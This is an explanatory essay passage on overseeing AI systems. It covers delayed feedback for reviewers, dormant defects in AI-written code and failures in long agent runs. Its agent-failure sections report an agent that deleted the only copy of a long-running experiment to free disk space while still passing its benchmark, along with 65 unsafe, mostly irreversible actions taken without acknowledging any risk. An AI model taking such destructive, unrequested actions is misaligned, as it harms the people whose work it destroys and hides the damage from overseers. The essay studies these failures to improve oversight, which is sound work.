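The first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions is hard for overseers of AI to meet, because a new model may make different mistakes from the one they learned on. The second is often harder. A reviewer who rejects a change rarely finds out whether it would have worked, just as the personnel manager rarely finds out how rejected applicants would have done. If colleagues quietly repair an approved change, the approval looks like a better decision than it was.

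Even when people see an AI system's errors immediately, their trust depends on more than the number of errors. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to play a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI system classify 14 images. In most groups, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it came. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last.

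The effect was clear only in the military scenario, and the interaction between timing and severity was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) once the analysis excluded people who saw no mistake. The study measured trust, not how well people caught errors. But overseers who check less when they trust more would check less after a long run without mistakes, even though the system's error rate was the same regardless of when the mistake occurred. People who saw no mistake trusted the system most, and a reviewer is in the same position while a system's faults stay hidden.

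Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Long use of AI may erode the skills an overseer needs, as a later section describes for doctors.

### How to train overseers

The most direct remedy is to tell reviewers what became of the output they approved. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback, and Kahneman and Klein observe that they tend to know the limits of their expertise. But knowing the outcome may not help much by itself. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports that earlier studies found outcome feedback did not improve performance in tasks that change over time. In the paper's own experiment, people managing simulated software projects performed best when they received "cognitive feedback", which explains how the parts of a task affect one another, and second best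 when they received guidance beforehand. A useful report would therefore trace the failure to the line the reviewer approved and the sign she missed. The company could also run some rejected changes in an isolated test system to learn how often reviewers turn down good work.

Follow-up still takes as long as the faults take to surface. The company can avoid that wait by slipping changes it knows are faulty into the stream of real ones and telling the reviewer within minutes which she missed. The evidence that this works is indirect. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people find simple, valid cues if they get enough practice and rapid feedback that isn't misleading. In Hogarth and colleagues' framework, the practice cases also have to match the real ones. Old faults that have since surfaced are probably the most realistic test cases, though they overrepresent faults with short delays.

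Simulation can compress the delay. A beer game covers about 36 weeks in a 90-minute session. In experiments that the 2015 paper summarises, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a random process play out repeatedly before asking them about probabilities. The participants then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong. Later players of Sterman's investment game also made significantly better decisions after receiving new instructions and a decision rule. An overseer could practise on a simulated product whose faults surface months later in game time, but would learn only about the delays that the designers thought to include.

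Reviewers can also record a probability with each approval, such as a 1% chance of a serious fault within six months. If five of 100 such changes fail, the reviewer was probably overconfident, and anyone can see this from the records without relying on memory. Scoring reveals a lack of skill more reliably than it builds skill. The political scientist Philip Tetlock scored experts' long-term political forecasts over many years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this result to the task of long-term political forecasting, which they consider impossible.

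Before a team carries out a plan, it can hold what Klein calls a "premortem", in which members imagine that the plan has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. The method is based on a finding that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. More criticisms do not guarantee a better decision, but a premortem requires no outcomes, so a team can hold one on the day of a release, when it has no other feedback.

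### Whether analysis can replace experience

This may matter less if overseers can rely on explicit analysis instead of intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no clear difference. Rules do better where cues are weak because they apply the same weights every time.

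Some of this gain requires no new outcome data. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Sterman found a smaller effect when he replaced the beer-game players with models of their own ordering, which reduced costs by about 5%.

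A reviewer's checklist or an automated test could bring the same consistency to AI oversight, but it can only apply what its makers already know. A rule meant to predict outcomes rather than copy a reviewer also needs a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. AI oversight often lacks all three, because a new model can introduce new kinds of faults before the old model's faults have become visible.

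## Dormant defects in software and in AI-written code

On 12 November 2026, people in dozens of countries lost access to their email because of a defect that Microsoft had shipped in July. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was down or unreliable from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some British health services switched to paper records, and a Taiwanese financial company confirmed its trades by fax. One analyst estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft Outlook, Teams outage eases after over a day; recovery timeline uncertain* (2026).

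The fault was in the gateway servers that carry most Microsoft 365 traffic. In July Microsoft changed the Windows code on these servers to fix an earlier problem. Under heavy load, the new code made many processes wait for the same locked resource, which used up a server's processor time and memory. The waiting was worse on newer machines with many processor cores. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that the company's load tests missed the fault because they had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Microsoft then released the change gradually over several weeks, saw no problems, and ran it worldwide for more than three months.

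Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the trigger to a combination of three conditions: planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had shifted onto the gateways that carried email, and North America had reached its daily peak. The company considers this combination normal and holds that it would have caused no disruption without the defect. In its preliminary report five days earlier, the company had said that nearly 14% of capacity was out of service because of an "unrelated issue" from the day before, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

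Suppose a server locks up when its load is 25% above the usual daily peak. With 14% of the servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual. If the Teams traffic adds another 10%, the load at the busiest time of day is 28% above the usual peak. Neither change alone would have locked up the servers, and even both together would not have done so at night.

Microsoft's safety mechanism then spread the failure. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to servers that still worked, which raised their load until they locked up too. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding in under two hours. With the same traffic, each server in the remaining fifth would have had five times its normal load. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem disabled them.

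A fault that needs several conditions at once can stay dormant for a long time, even in a heavily used system. If capacity is low on one day in ten, and Teams traffic independently shifts on one day in ten, the two coincide on one day in 100. The average wait is then 100 days, and the chance of no failure in the first 90 days is 40%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why three months of worldwide use without trouble were weak evidence that the July change was safe.

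The long onset lag also slowed the correction. Engineers got a high-priority alert as the main outage began, and about three hours later they had established that servers were failing and that total traffic had not risen. Normally they could have switched off a recent change, but this one was months old, and the company's usual tools "were unable to quickly revert the change", as Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote in a post that Constantin quotes. The engineers had to write a new update, which they began installing 15 hours after the alert.

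Microsoft said on 13 November that the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In the same post, two days before its preliminary report, the company blamed an earlier "network capacity upgrade", not the July fix it later identified. The statement does not establish whether a coding assistant helped write that fix, but the defect would have behaved the same way whoever wrote it.

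### How long vulnerabilities stay in large projects

Serious defects often last much longer than four months. The best records are of vulnerabilities, defects that an attacker can exploit, because open-source projects publish them along with their fixes. Kees Cook, a security engineer who works on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, calculated in 2016 that the kernel's known vulnerabilities had lasted about five years on average. Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the average across several large open-source projects was about four years. It was around two years for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and around seven for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic.

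These lifetimes run from the change that introduced the vulnerability to the change that removed it, so they are not onset lags. In many cases, a researcher found the flaw and the project fixed it before any attacker used it.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a flaw that has survived for five years is as likely to survive another year as a new flaw is to survive its first. With an average lifetime of four years, about 22% of vulnerabilities would disappear in their first year and one in twelve would last more than ten years. The true average is probably longer, because researchers can measure only the vulnerabilities that someone has found.

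In 2026 AI models began to find some of the oldest dormant defects. Anthropic reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the error, which appears only when a single video frame is divided into 65,536 slices, far more than any ordinary video uses. The mistake dated from 2003 but became exploitable only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Around the same time, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude Code to find a 23-year-old flaw in the Linux kernel.

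### What becomes of defects in AI-written code

Coding assistants have not been widely used long enough to leave 20-year-old defects. Liu and colleagues, whose study includes the Firecrawl bug, measured what happened to defects from about the first two years. They studied commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history.

The researchers searched public GitHub records for projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. They then scanned each project's history for commits with an explicit mark of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. Across 6,299 projects, they found 302,579 such commits by five assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin.

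To attribute defects to commits, the researchers ran static analysis, which inspects code without executing it, on each changed file immediately before and after the commit. They attributed a warning to the AI only if it appeared only in the later version and concerned a line that the commit had changed. They then looked for the same warning in the project's latest version. Because later edits may have moved it, they matched it by the rule broken and the surrounding lines.

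There were 484,366 issues in total. Code smells, which make code harder to understand or maintain but do not necessarily break it, accounted for 89.3% of them. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, which can make a program fail, and 4.7% were security issues. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue.

Some code smells can delay the discovery of a failure even though they don't cause one. The most common, with 41,374 cases, was overly broad error handling. In the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote code that loads a data file and continues without a message if anything goes wrong. If the file were damaged, someone might notice the missing data only much later. The project fixed this code within hours.

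Other defects cause failures only under particular conditions. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit to a search tool in the crewAI project. The request works if the remote server answers, but otherwise the program may hang indefinitely. The line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked. In another project, Copilot wrote code that passes a command to the operating system in a risky way. The command contained no outside input, so the code was not necessarily exploitable, but a later change could have made it so, as the 2010 change did in FFmpeg. A human developer noticed the risk and removed it.

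#### Survival by age

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could follow, 105,364 (22.7%) were still present in the latest version. The number of these surviving issues had grown from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

| Time since the commit | AI commits | Issues followed | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 28.2% |
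| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues still present goes up and down in the table because each row describes different issues, in different projects and often from different versions of the assistants. If the same issues had been followed over time, the share could only have fallen. Still, almost four fifths of the issues in the youngest group were already gone, compared with a slightly smaller share in the oldest. One plausible explanation is that developers remove most issues within weeks, while they are still working on the new code, and that the ones they miss tend to stay.

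AI commits also removed existing issues, fixing slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748). But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 security issues for each one fixed. The method probably makes the assistants look better than they were, because it counted new warnings only on changed lines but counted any old warning that disappeared as fixed, even if the commit had just deleted the code.

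### What these figures can and cannot measure

A warning from an analysis tool does not mean that the code has failed. Some of the faulty lines may never run, and some warnings are wrong. When two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, about 14% were false alarms. The total also exaggerates the number of separate mistakes, because one mistake can set off many warnings. A programmer who forgets to import a module may get a warning wherever the code uses it. The 27,677 commits with issues had 17.5 each on average.

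Static analysis also misses many of the defects with the longest delays. It generally can't detect faults like the Microsoft defect, which depended on the number of processor cores and the amount of traffic. Of the 28,931 correctness issues in the study, 82% were undefined variables or references, which a free tool can find in seconds. The hand check included only issues that the tools had flagged, so it can't be used to estimate how many defects they missed. The study therefore measures how long projects leave easily detectable problems in place, and provides much less evidence about faults that are hard to find.

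The survival figure describes a single moment and omits the date each issue disappeared, so it cannot be used to calculate an average lifetime. The youngest issues have also had little time to disappear. Issues counted as resolved when someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody had noticed them. Liu and colleagues think their rates may slightly understate persistence for this reason.

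Matching errors add to the uncertainty about the exact survival rate. In the hand check, the software was wrong about whether an issue had survived in 15 of 99 cases. The published error rates imply that 48 of those 99 issues had really survived, about twice the share in the full dataset, so the sample may not be typical. If the sample's error rates held across the full dataset, the true survival rate would be about 16% instead of 22.7%. It still seems safe to conclude that a substantial minority of issues persists.

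The study's most important gap is the lack of a comparison with human-written code. Liu and colleagues left it out deliberately because many developers use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human sample would contain an unknown amount of AI code. Their reason is good, but without a comparison their figures cannot show whether AI-written code is worse. Earlier research on human programmers also found that code smells can linger for a long time. A fair comparison could use commits from before coding assistants existed, matched by project, language and size of change, and follow them for the same number of months, although projects and analysis habits have changed since then.

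A 2025 study by Hao He and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, compared the development of 807 projects that adopted Cursor with that of other projects over the same period. The adopters worked faster for a while, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. This is better evidence of an effect of AI, although complex code is not necessarily defective.

### Tracing a vulnerability back to an AI tool

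Researchers can start with a known vulnerability and work back to its author, rather than start with AI-written code and look for problems. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for security advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability and usually receive an identifying number. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which people let an AI tool write software and barely read the result.

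The Vibe Security Radar relies on the fact that a project's history records who changed each line and when. The tracing goes as follows:

1. The software collects advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
2. It finds the lines that the fix changed or removed, and asks the version history which earlier commit last changed them. Programmers call this command "blame".
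3. It checks that earlier commit for marks of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. A language model studies the fix to work out what the vulnerability was. It then judges whether the suspected commit really introduced it or only touched the same file.

The second step is based on a method that Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published in 2005. It works well when the fix replaces a faulty line, but badly when the fault was a missing check, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no old line to trace. The history can also point to someone who only tidied the line years after someone else made the mistake, so the fourth step is needed.

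One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can instruct through chat services. It was supposed to accept messages only from approved senders, but a commit with Claude Code's mark let it compare senders' display names with the approved list. Users can change their display names, so an attacker could get messages accepted by changing theirs to an approved sender's ID. The check would have appeared to work for honest users, so ordinary use was unlikely to reveal the fault.

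By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab had scanned 46,831 advisories dating back to May 2025 and linked 78 published vulnerabilities to AI tools. Of those 78, 43 were of high or critical severity.

#### Why 78 is a lower bound

The software could trace a fix for only 24% of those advisories, or about 11,200. If AI-written code was equally common behind the others, the total would be about 325. This estimate is rough because projects that publish their fixes may differ from those that do not. The count also excludes closed-source software and every vulnerability where the AI tool left no mark or the developer deleted the mark. Some of the 78 may be false positives, because the version history and the language model can both be wrong, but the count probably misses many more vulnerabilities than it wrongly includes.

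The count also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet. The table of AI commits above gives an idea of how many there may be. The cumulative number of commits roughly doubled in each of the last two three-month periods, so most AI-written code was very young. Suppose that vulnerabilities grow at the same pace, and that people find each one at a constant rate $r$ per year. If $g$ is the growth rate per year, the share already found approaches

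$$\frac{r}{r+g}$$

and the average age at discovery among those found is $1/(r+g)$. A four-year average lifetime means $r = 0.25$, and doubling every three months means $g \approx 2.77$. About 8% of the vulnerabilities would then be known, and the known ones would have lasted four months on average. Someone who looked only at published cases could easily conclude that vulnerabilities in AI-written code come to light twelve times faster than they really do.

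Nobody knows yet whether vulnerabilities in AI-written code last as long as older ones did. AI-assisted searching may shorten their lifetimes considerably. The 78 cases show that AI tools have written exploitable code that ended up in real projects. They do not give a rate, because Georgia Tech SSLab has no matching count of human-written vulnerabilities per line of code.

### Whether AI creates defects faster than it finds them

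AI tools can write code much faster than people can check it. Liu and colleagues describe a compiler published by Anthropic, to which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines in 3,957 commits within a few weeks. At 400 lines an hour, already a brisk pace, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to read them once. Liu and colleagues consider a thorough human review of all the code unlikely at the pace Claude added it.

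AI also makes it easier to search old code for defects. By Little's law, the average number of undiscovered defects equals the rate at which new ones are introduced multiplied by the average time they stay hidden. If AI quadruples the rate of new vulnerabilities but cuts the average time they stay hidden from four years to one, the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities eventually returns to its original level. If that time falls only to two years, the number doubles.

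No published measurement shows which of these is closer to the truth. The ratio of 1.5 security issues introduced for each one fixed covers all kinds of AI commits, most of which were probably not attempts to find security flaws. If a project used one assistant to write features and another to search for vulnerabilities, the ratio would be a poor measure of how well the second one worked. The finds in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are striking successes, and a fair measure would also need to include the defects that the models overlooked.

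There is stronger evidence that AI moves the delay to a later stage. When Anthropic announced the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that its model had found. Maintainers have to confirm each report, then write and release a fix that breaks nothing else, and many of them are volunteers. Some were already overloaded with worthless AI-generated reports from other people. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward programme for security reports in January 2026, partly because of such reports.

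When a search finds a latent fault before it does harm, only the correction lag remains, which is a large gain if the fix arrives quickly. But attackers can run similar searches, and a published fix shows them where the old version is vulnerable. A flaw that was harmless for 20 years because nobody knew about it may become dangerous within days of its discovery, especially for users who are slow to install updates.

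The benefit is therefore likely to be greatest where a project can check code before releasing it. Standard tools would have caught most of the undefined variables in Liu and colleagues' data, without advanced AI, if projects had required them to run before every merge. A capable model can also look for subtler mistakes at that point, when the author still remembers the code and no user depends on it. This should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the code, because a model reviewing its own code would bring the same misunderstandings to the review.

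Reading the code may still not be enough to find faults like Microsoft's. Somebody would have had to suspect that the new locking behaviour would fail on machines with many cores, and then test it. A load test on the newest servers, with some of them switched off and the Teams traffic added, would have been much more likely to expose the defect in July.

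## Early mistakes in long agent tasks

An AI agent's mistake can disrupt its own later work on the same task. A coding agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps on one task, each consisting of some reasoning, an action such as a command, and the computer's response. Researchers call the full record of these steps a trajectory. When an early step is wrong, the agent builds later steps on it, often long before any sign of trouble appears.

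*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 model had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it tried to switch to the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. No error appeared until step 23, when the version control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

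### How one wrong belief spreads

The failed command led to damage only because the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then took steps in the wrong folder that would all have been reasonable in the right one. It could have checked which folder it was in with one more command, but it saw no reason to.

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The runs had a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign came at about step 16. The most common cause, at 31%, was an assumption that the agent had not verified. A separate model that read the runs as they unfolded flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before the agent reached the point from which it never recovered.

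A wrong belief can persist through repeated checks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of travel-planning agents, one of which mistook the nightly price of a lodging for the price of two nights. Later agents reviewed the plan and corrected a separate error in the food and activities budget, but they kept the wrong lodging total.

Evidence against an agent's mistaken belief is often already in the trajectory. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found such evidence before the failure in 72% of them. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. These figures are rough because a language model annotated the runs and no human checked its labels. Zhao and colleagues, whose labels were checked by people, found something similar. Error signals were about equally common in successful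 and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

Longer tasks also offer more opportunities for a first error. If each step has an independent chance $p$ of a fresh error, the chance of at least one in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step independently has a 3% chance of error, a 28-step task has a 57% chance of containing at least one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumption to calculate the longest task that a model would complete without error half the time. That is about 23 steps at a 3% error rate and 69 at 1%, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

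The formula assumes that one error ruins the task and that the error rate never changes, but neither is true of real agents. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Sinha and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that earlier errors can cause later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and had the models keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then rewrote the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

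Reasoning probably gives less protection against a false premise. The agent in the wrong folder explained its actions as it worked, and its explanations made sense given what it believed.

### What happens after the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs to find out how often agents recover from a first mistake. In 1,851 of the runs, agents worked on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench (which the paper calls computer use), in 565 they fixed problems in real software projects, and in 102 they analysed biological data. Most of the agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's agents probably make fewer mistakes.

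The researchers counted a step as an error only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Reading a file, for example, did not count because it changes nothing. The first mistake was the earliest error in a run. Two people independently looked for it in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed well on its position, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

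About 1,120 runs contained a first mistake. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of these runs, which Rahman and colleagues define as recovery. In 38.5%, the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to language models that read the trajectories. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because of an error message. Without an error message, they noticed only about one time in seven.

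| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps per run | 28 | 33 |
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs that ended on a correct-looking step | 70.7% | 87.6% |

An error is thus 11 to 14 times more likely right after another error. Some of this is surely one error causing another, but errors also cluster because some tasks are harder and some agents are weaker. If errors occurred at random at the rates in the table, 57% of the software runs and 83% of the computer-use runs would contain at least one, but only about 46% and 45% did. The errors that Sinha and colleagues inserted are therefore better evidence of cause and effect, although their task was much simpler.

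At these rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps on average in software tasks and 2.4 in computer use. The agent then often returns to steps that are sensible given its assumptions, which helps explain why failed runs can look normal at the end. Across both kinds of task, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step annotators had labelled correct (83.5% in one of the paper's figures). The label means only that the step was reasonable at the time, so someone who compared the finished work with the task might still have noticed many of these failures.

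#### The deleted experiment

An agent can pass the final test and still do harm during the run. In one case, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. The build then succeeded, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. But the folder had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

The harm was immediate, so there was no onset lag. The detection lag would last until somebody looked for the experiment, and nobody had a reason to look because the score was passing.

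Rahman and colleagues audited all the runs for actions like this and found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for its task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk. Depending on which language model judged them, between 3 and 14 of the solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a week would face 3 to 12 such incidents a week.

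### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this gap to feedback from the environment. In a software project, a failing test can expose a mistake the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. They argue that the command-line tasks offered less such feedback, so agents often noticed a problem but could not fix it.

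One of their results fits this explanation well. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, but they recovered as often in those cases as when they noticed the mistake. Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they didn't. Recovery apparently depended much less on whether the agents noticed a mistake than on their environment.

But the tasks also differed in difficulty. The paper's figures imply that agents solved about 75% of the software tasks and 37% of the computer-use tasks. Among runs without a labelled mistake, the rates were about 77% and 51%, so about two-thirds of the gap remained even when the agent had no labelled mistake to recover from.

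The other half is harder to attribute to general difficulty. In software, runs with a first mistake succeeded about 5 percentage points less often than other runs, while in computer use they succeeded about 32 points less often. Better feedback would produce this pattern, but so would more serious mistakes in the command-line tasks. The annotators may also have flagged more harmless slips in software. Error signals were about as common in Zhao and colleagues' failed command-line runs as in their successful ones, so a lack of signals cannot be the full explanation there.

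Rahman and colleagues call the comparison "directional". Their explanation is plausible and would be fairly easy to check by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without tests they can run. Until someone does, we know less about the effect of feedback than the difference between 72% and 19% suggests.

### Finding the decisive step

When an agent's run fails, the most conspicuous step is often only a consequence of an earlier mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover looked worse than the click. Their method therefore raises a step's error score if later suspicious steps depended on it.

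Failed runs also contain many mistakes that did not cause the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, counted an average of 7.6 errors per run in 50 failed runs. Only one error per run was decisive, and agents later repaired 62% of the others. The researchers' method, TrajDebug, lists the errors and checks whether the agent corrected each one and whether it affected the outcome before choosing the decisive step.

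Benchmarks test this ability by giving a model a complete trajectory and comparing the step it picks with a human label. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their trajectories into a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The table gives each study's best published exact-match score. The scores are not directly comparable because the models and definitions differ.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | What the label marks | Best exact match |
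|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE, software | 306 | 28 | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence available | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | 541 | 35 | The same | 32.3% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29 | The earliest step whose correction could have saved the run | 52.8% |
| TrajErrBench, software | 86 | 120 | The same | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | The earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 24.1% |

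The TRAVERSE scores come from six large general-purpose models, and they are higher if near misses count. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the failed software runs but came within three steps in 49%. That may be enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it is less useful for an automatic system that has to decide where to intervene.

Even deciding whether a run contained an error was difficult. In software tasks, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged contained no error. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than two thirds of the flawed runs.

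People also disagree about where a long run went wrong. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements, but a program that scores 24% against such labels may still be closer to human performance than it appears.

#### Testing the labels by restarting the agent

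Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, found a way to check such labels without relying on anyone's judgment. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer after various steps, and let the agent continue from each point many times. The share of these attempts that succeeded gives an estimate of $V(h_t)$, the chance of success after step $t$. The loss at that step is

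$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when it searched for the wrong part of the program. The agent had not yet changed any code.

The researchers then asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake according to TRAVERSE's instructions. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. A human annotator did only somewhat better, with no fall at 5 of the 10 labels tested. These estimates can miss small drops because many rest on only 16 attempts before and after the step. Still, they suggest that many "first mistakes" are steps that look wrong but barely lower the agent's chance of success, or that come after the task is already lost. This may also explain why agents in Rahman and colleagues' software runs survived so many of them.

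Many failures have no single decisive step. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so their figures for recovery and detection exclude these runs. In Shen and colleagues' data, 30 of the 47 failures were gradual, meaning that no one step accounted for half of the total loss. A tool that must name one step will give a misleading answer in such cases, and correcting that step may not save the run.

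### What a small verifier can improve

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters that reads a trajectory and judges every step. They first trained it on worked examples and then rewarded it for matching the human labels. Most steps are correct, so a model could score well on a simple average by approving everything. For failed runs, they therefore multiplied the share of correct steps that Scout recognised by the share of wrong steps it caught, so that a model that approves everything gets zero for that part of the reward.

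Scout located first mistakes better than much larger models. To test whether this helps agents, the researchers took several finished attempts at each task and kept the one that Scout rated highest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems (from 75.6% to 78.0%), and on BixBench, the biology benchmark (from 50.1% to 53.2%).

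The result on Terminal-Bench is impressive for such a small model, but the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over the next best verifier is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent in the comparison solved 76.8% of the tasks without a verifier, so Scout's advantage was 1.2 percentage points.

Scout also chose among runs that had already ended, so the experiment did not test whether a verifier could stop an agent at its first mistake, as Rahman and colleagues hope. That may be difficult, since most of the failures that Zhao and colleagues' monitor caught were already beyond repair. Giving the monitor the task's requirements raised the share of failures it caught from 18% to 29%, so a live verifier would at least need a precise description of what the user wanted.

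Choosing among several attempts requires a separate copy of the environment for each one, and these copies would also have kept the original experiment safe until someone accepted the agent's work.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers can also save checkpoints and return to one when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

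An agent restored to an earlier state needs to know what went wrong. Qi and colleagues gave agents a diagnosis of their failed run before a second attempt, which raised success by 10.8% on average. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025), a monitor checked for problems such as looping, then rolled the agent back and gave it a message about the problem. This raised success rates by 6.9% to 23.5% on tasks where the agent had previously run into trouble.

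The checkpoint also has to cover the agent's environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores the agent's context and environment together while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that this kind of memory can mislead the agent, because some of it may no longer be true after the rollback. If the agent remembers installing a program that the rollback has removed, it starts again with the false belief that the program is installed. The paper's system therefore separates general lessons from claims about the current state.

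Choosing when to go back is just as important. Shen and colleagues calculated that abandoning a failing run and starting the task afresh would raise expected success from 44% to 57% if the agent did so when their measurements showed that a new attempt had better prospects. Restarting at the step that a judge model had labelled would instead lower expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because some judges also interrupted runs that were going to succeed. But the measurements took an average of 331 extra attempts per run, far too many for everyday use.

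#### Actions that a checkpoint cannot undo

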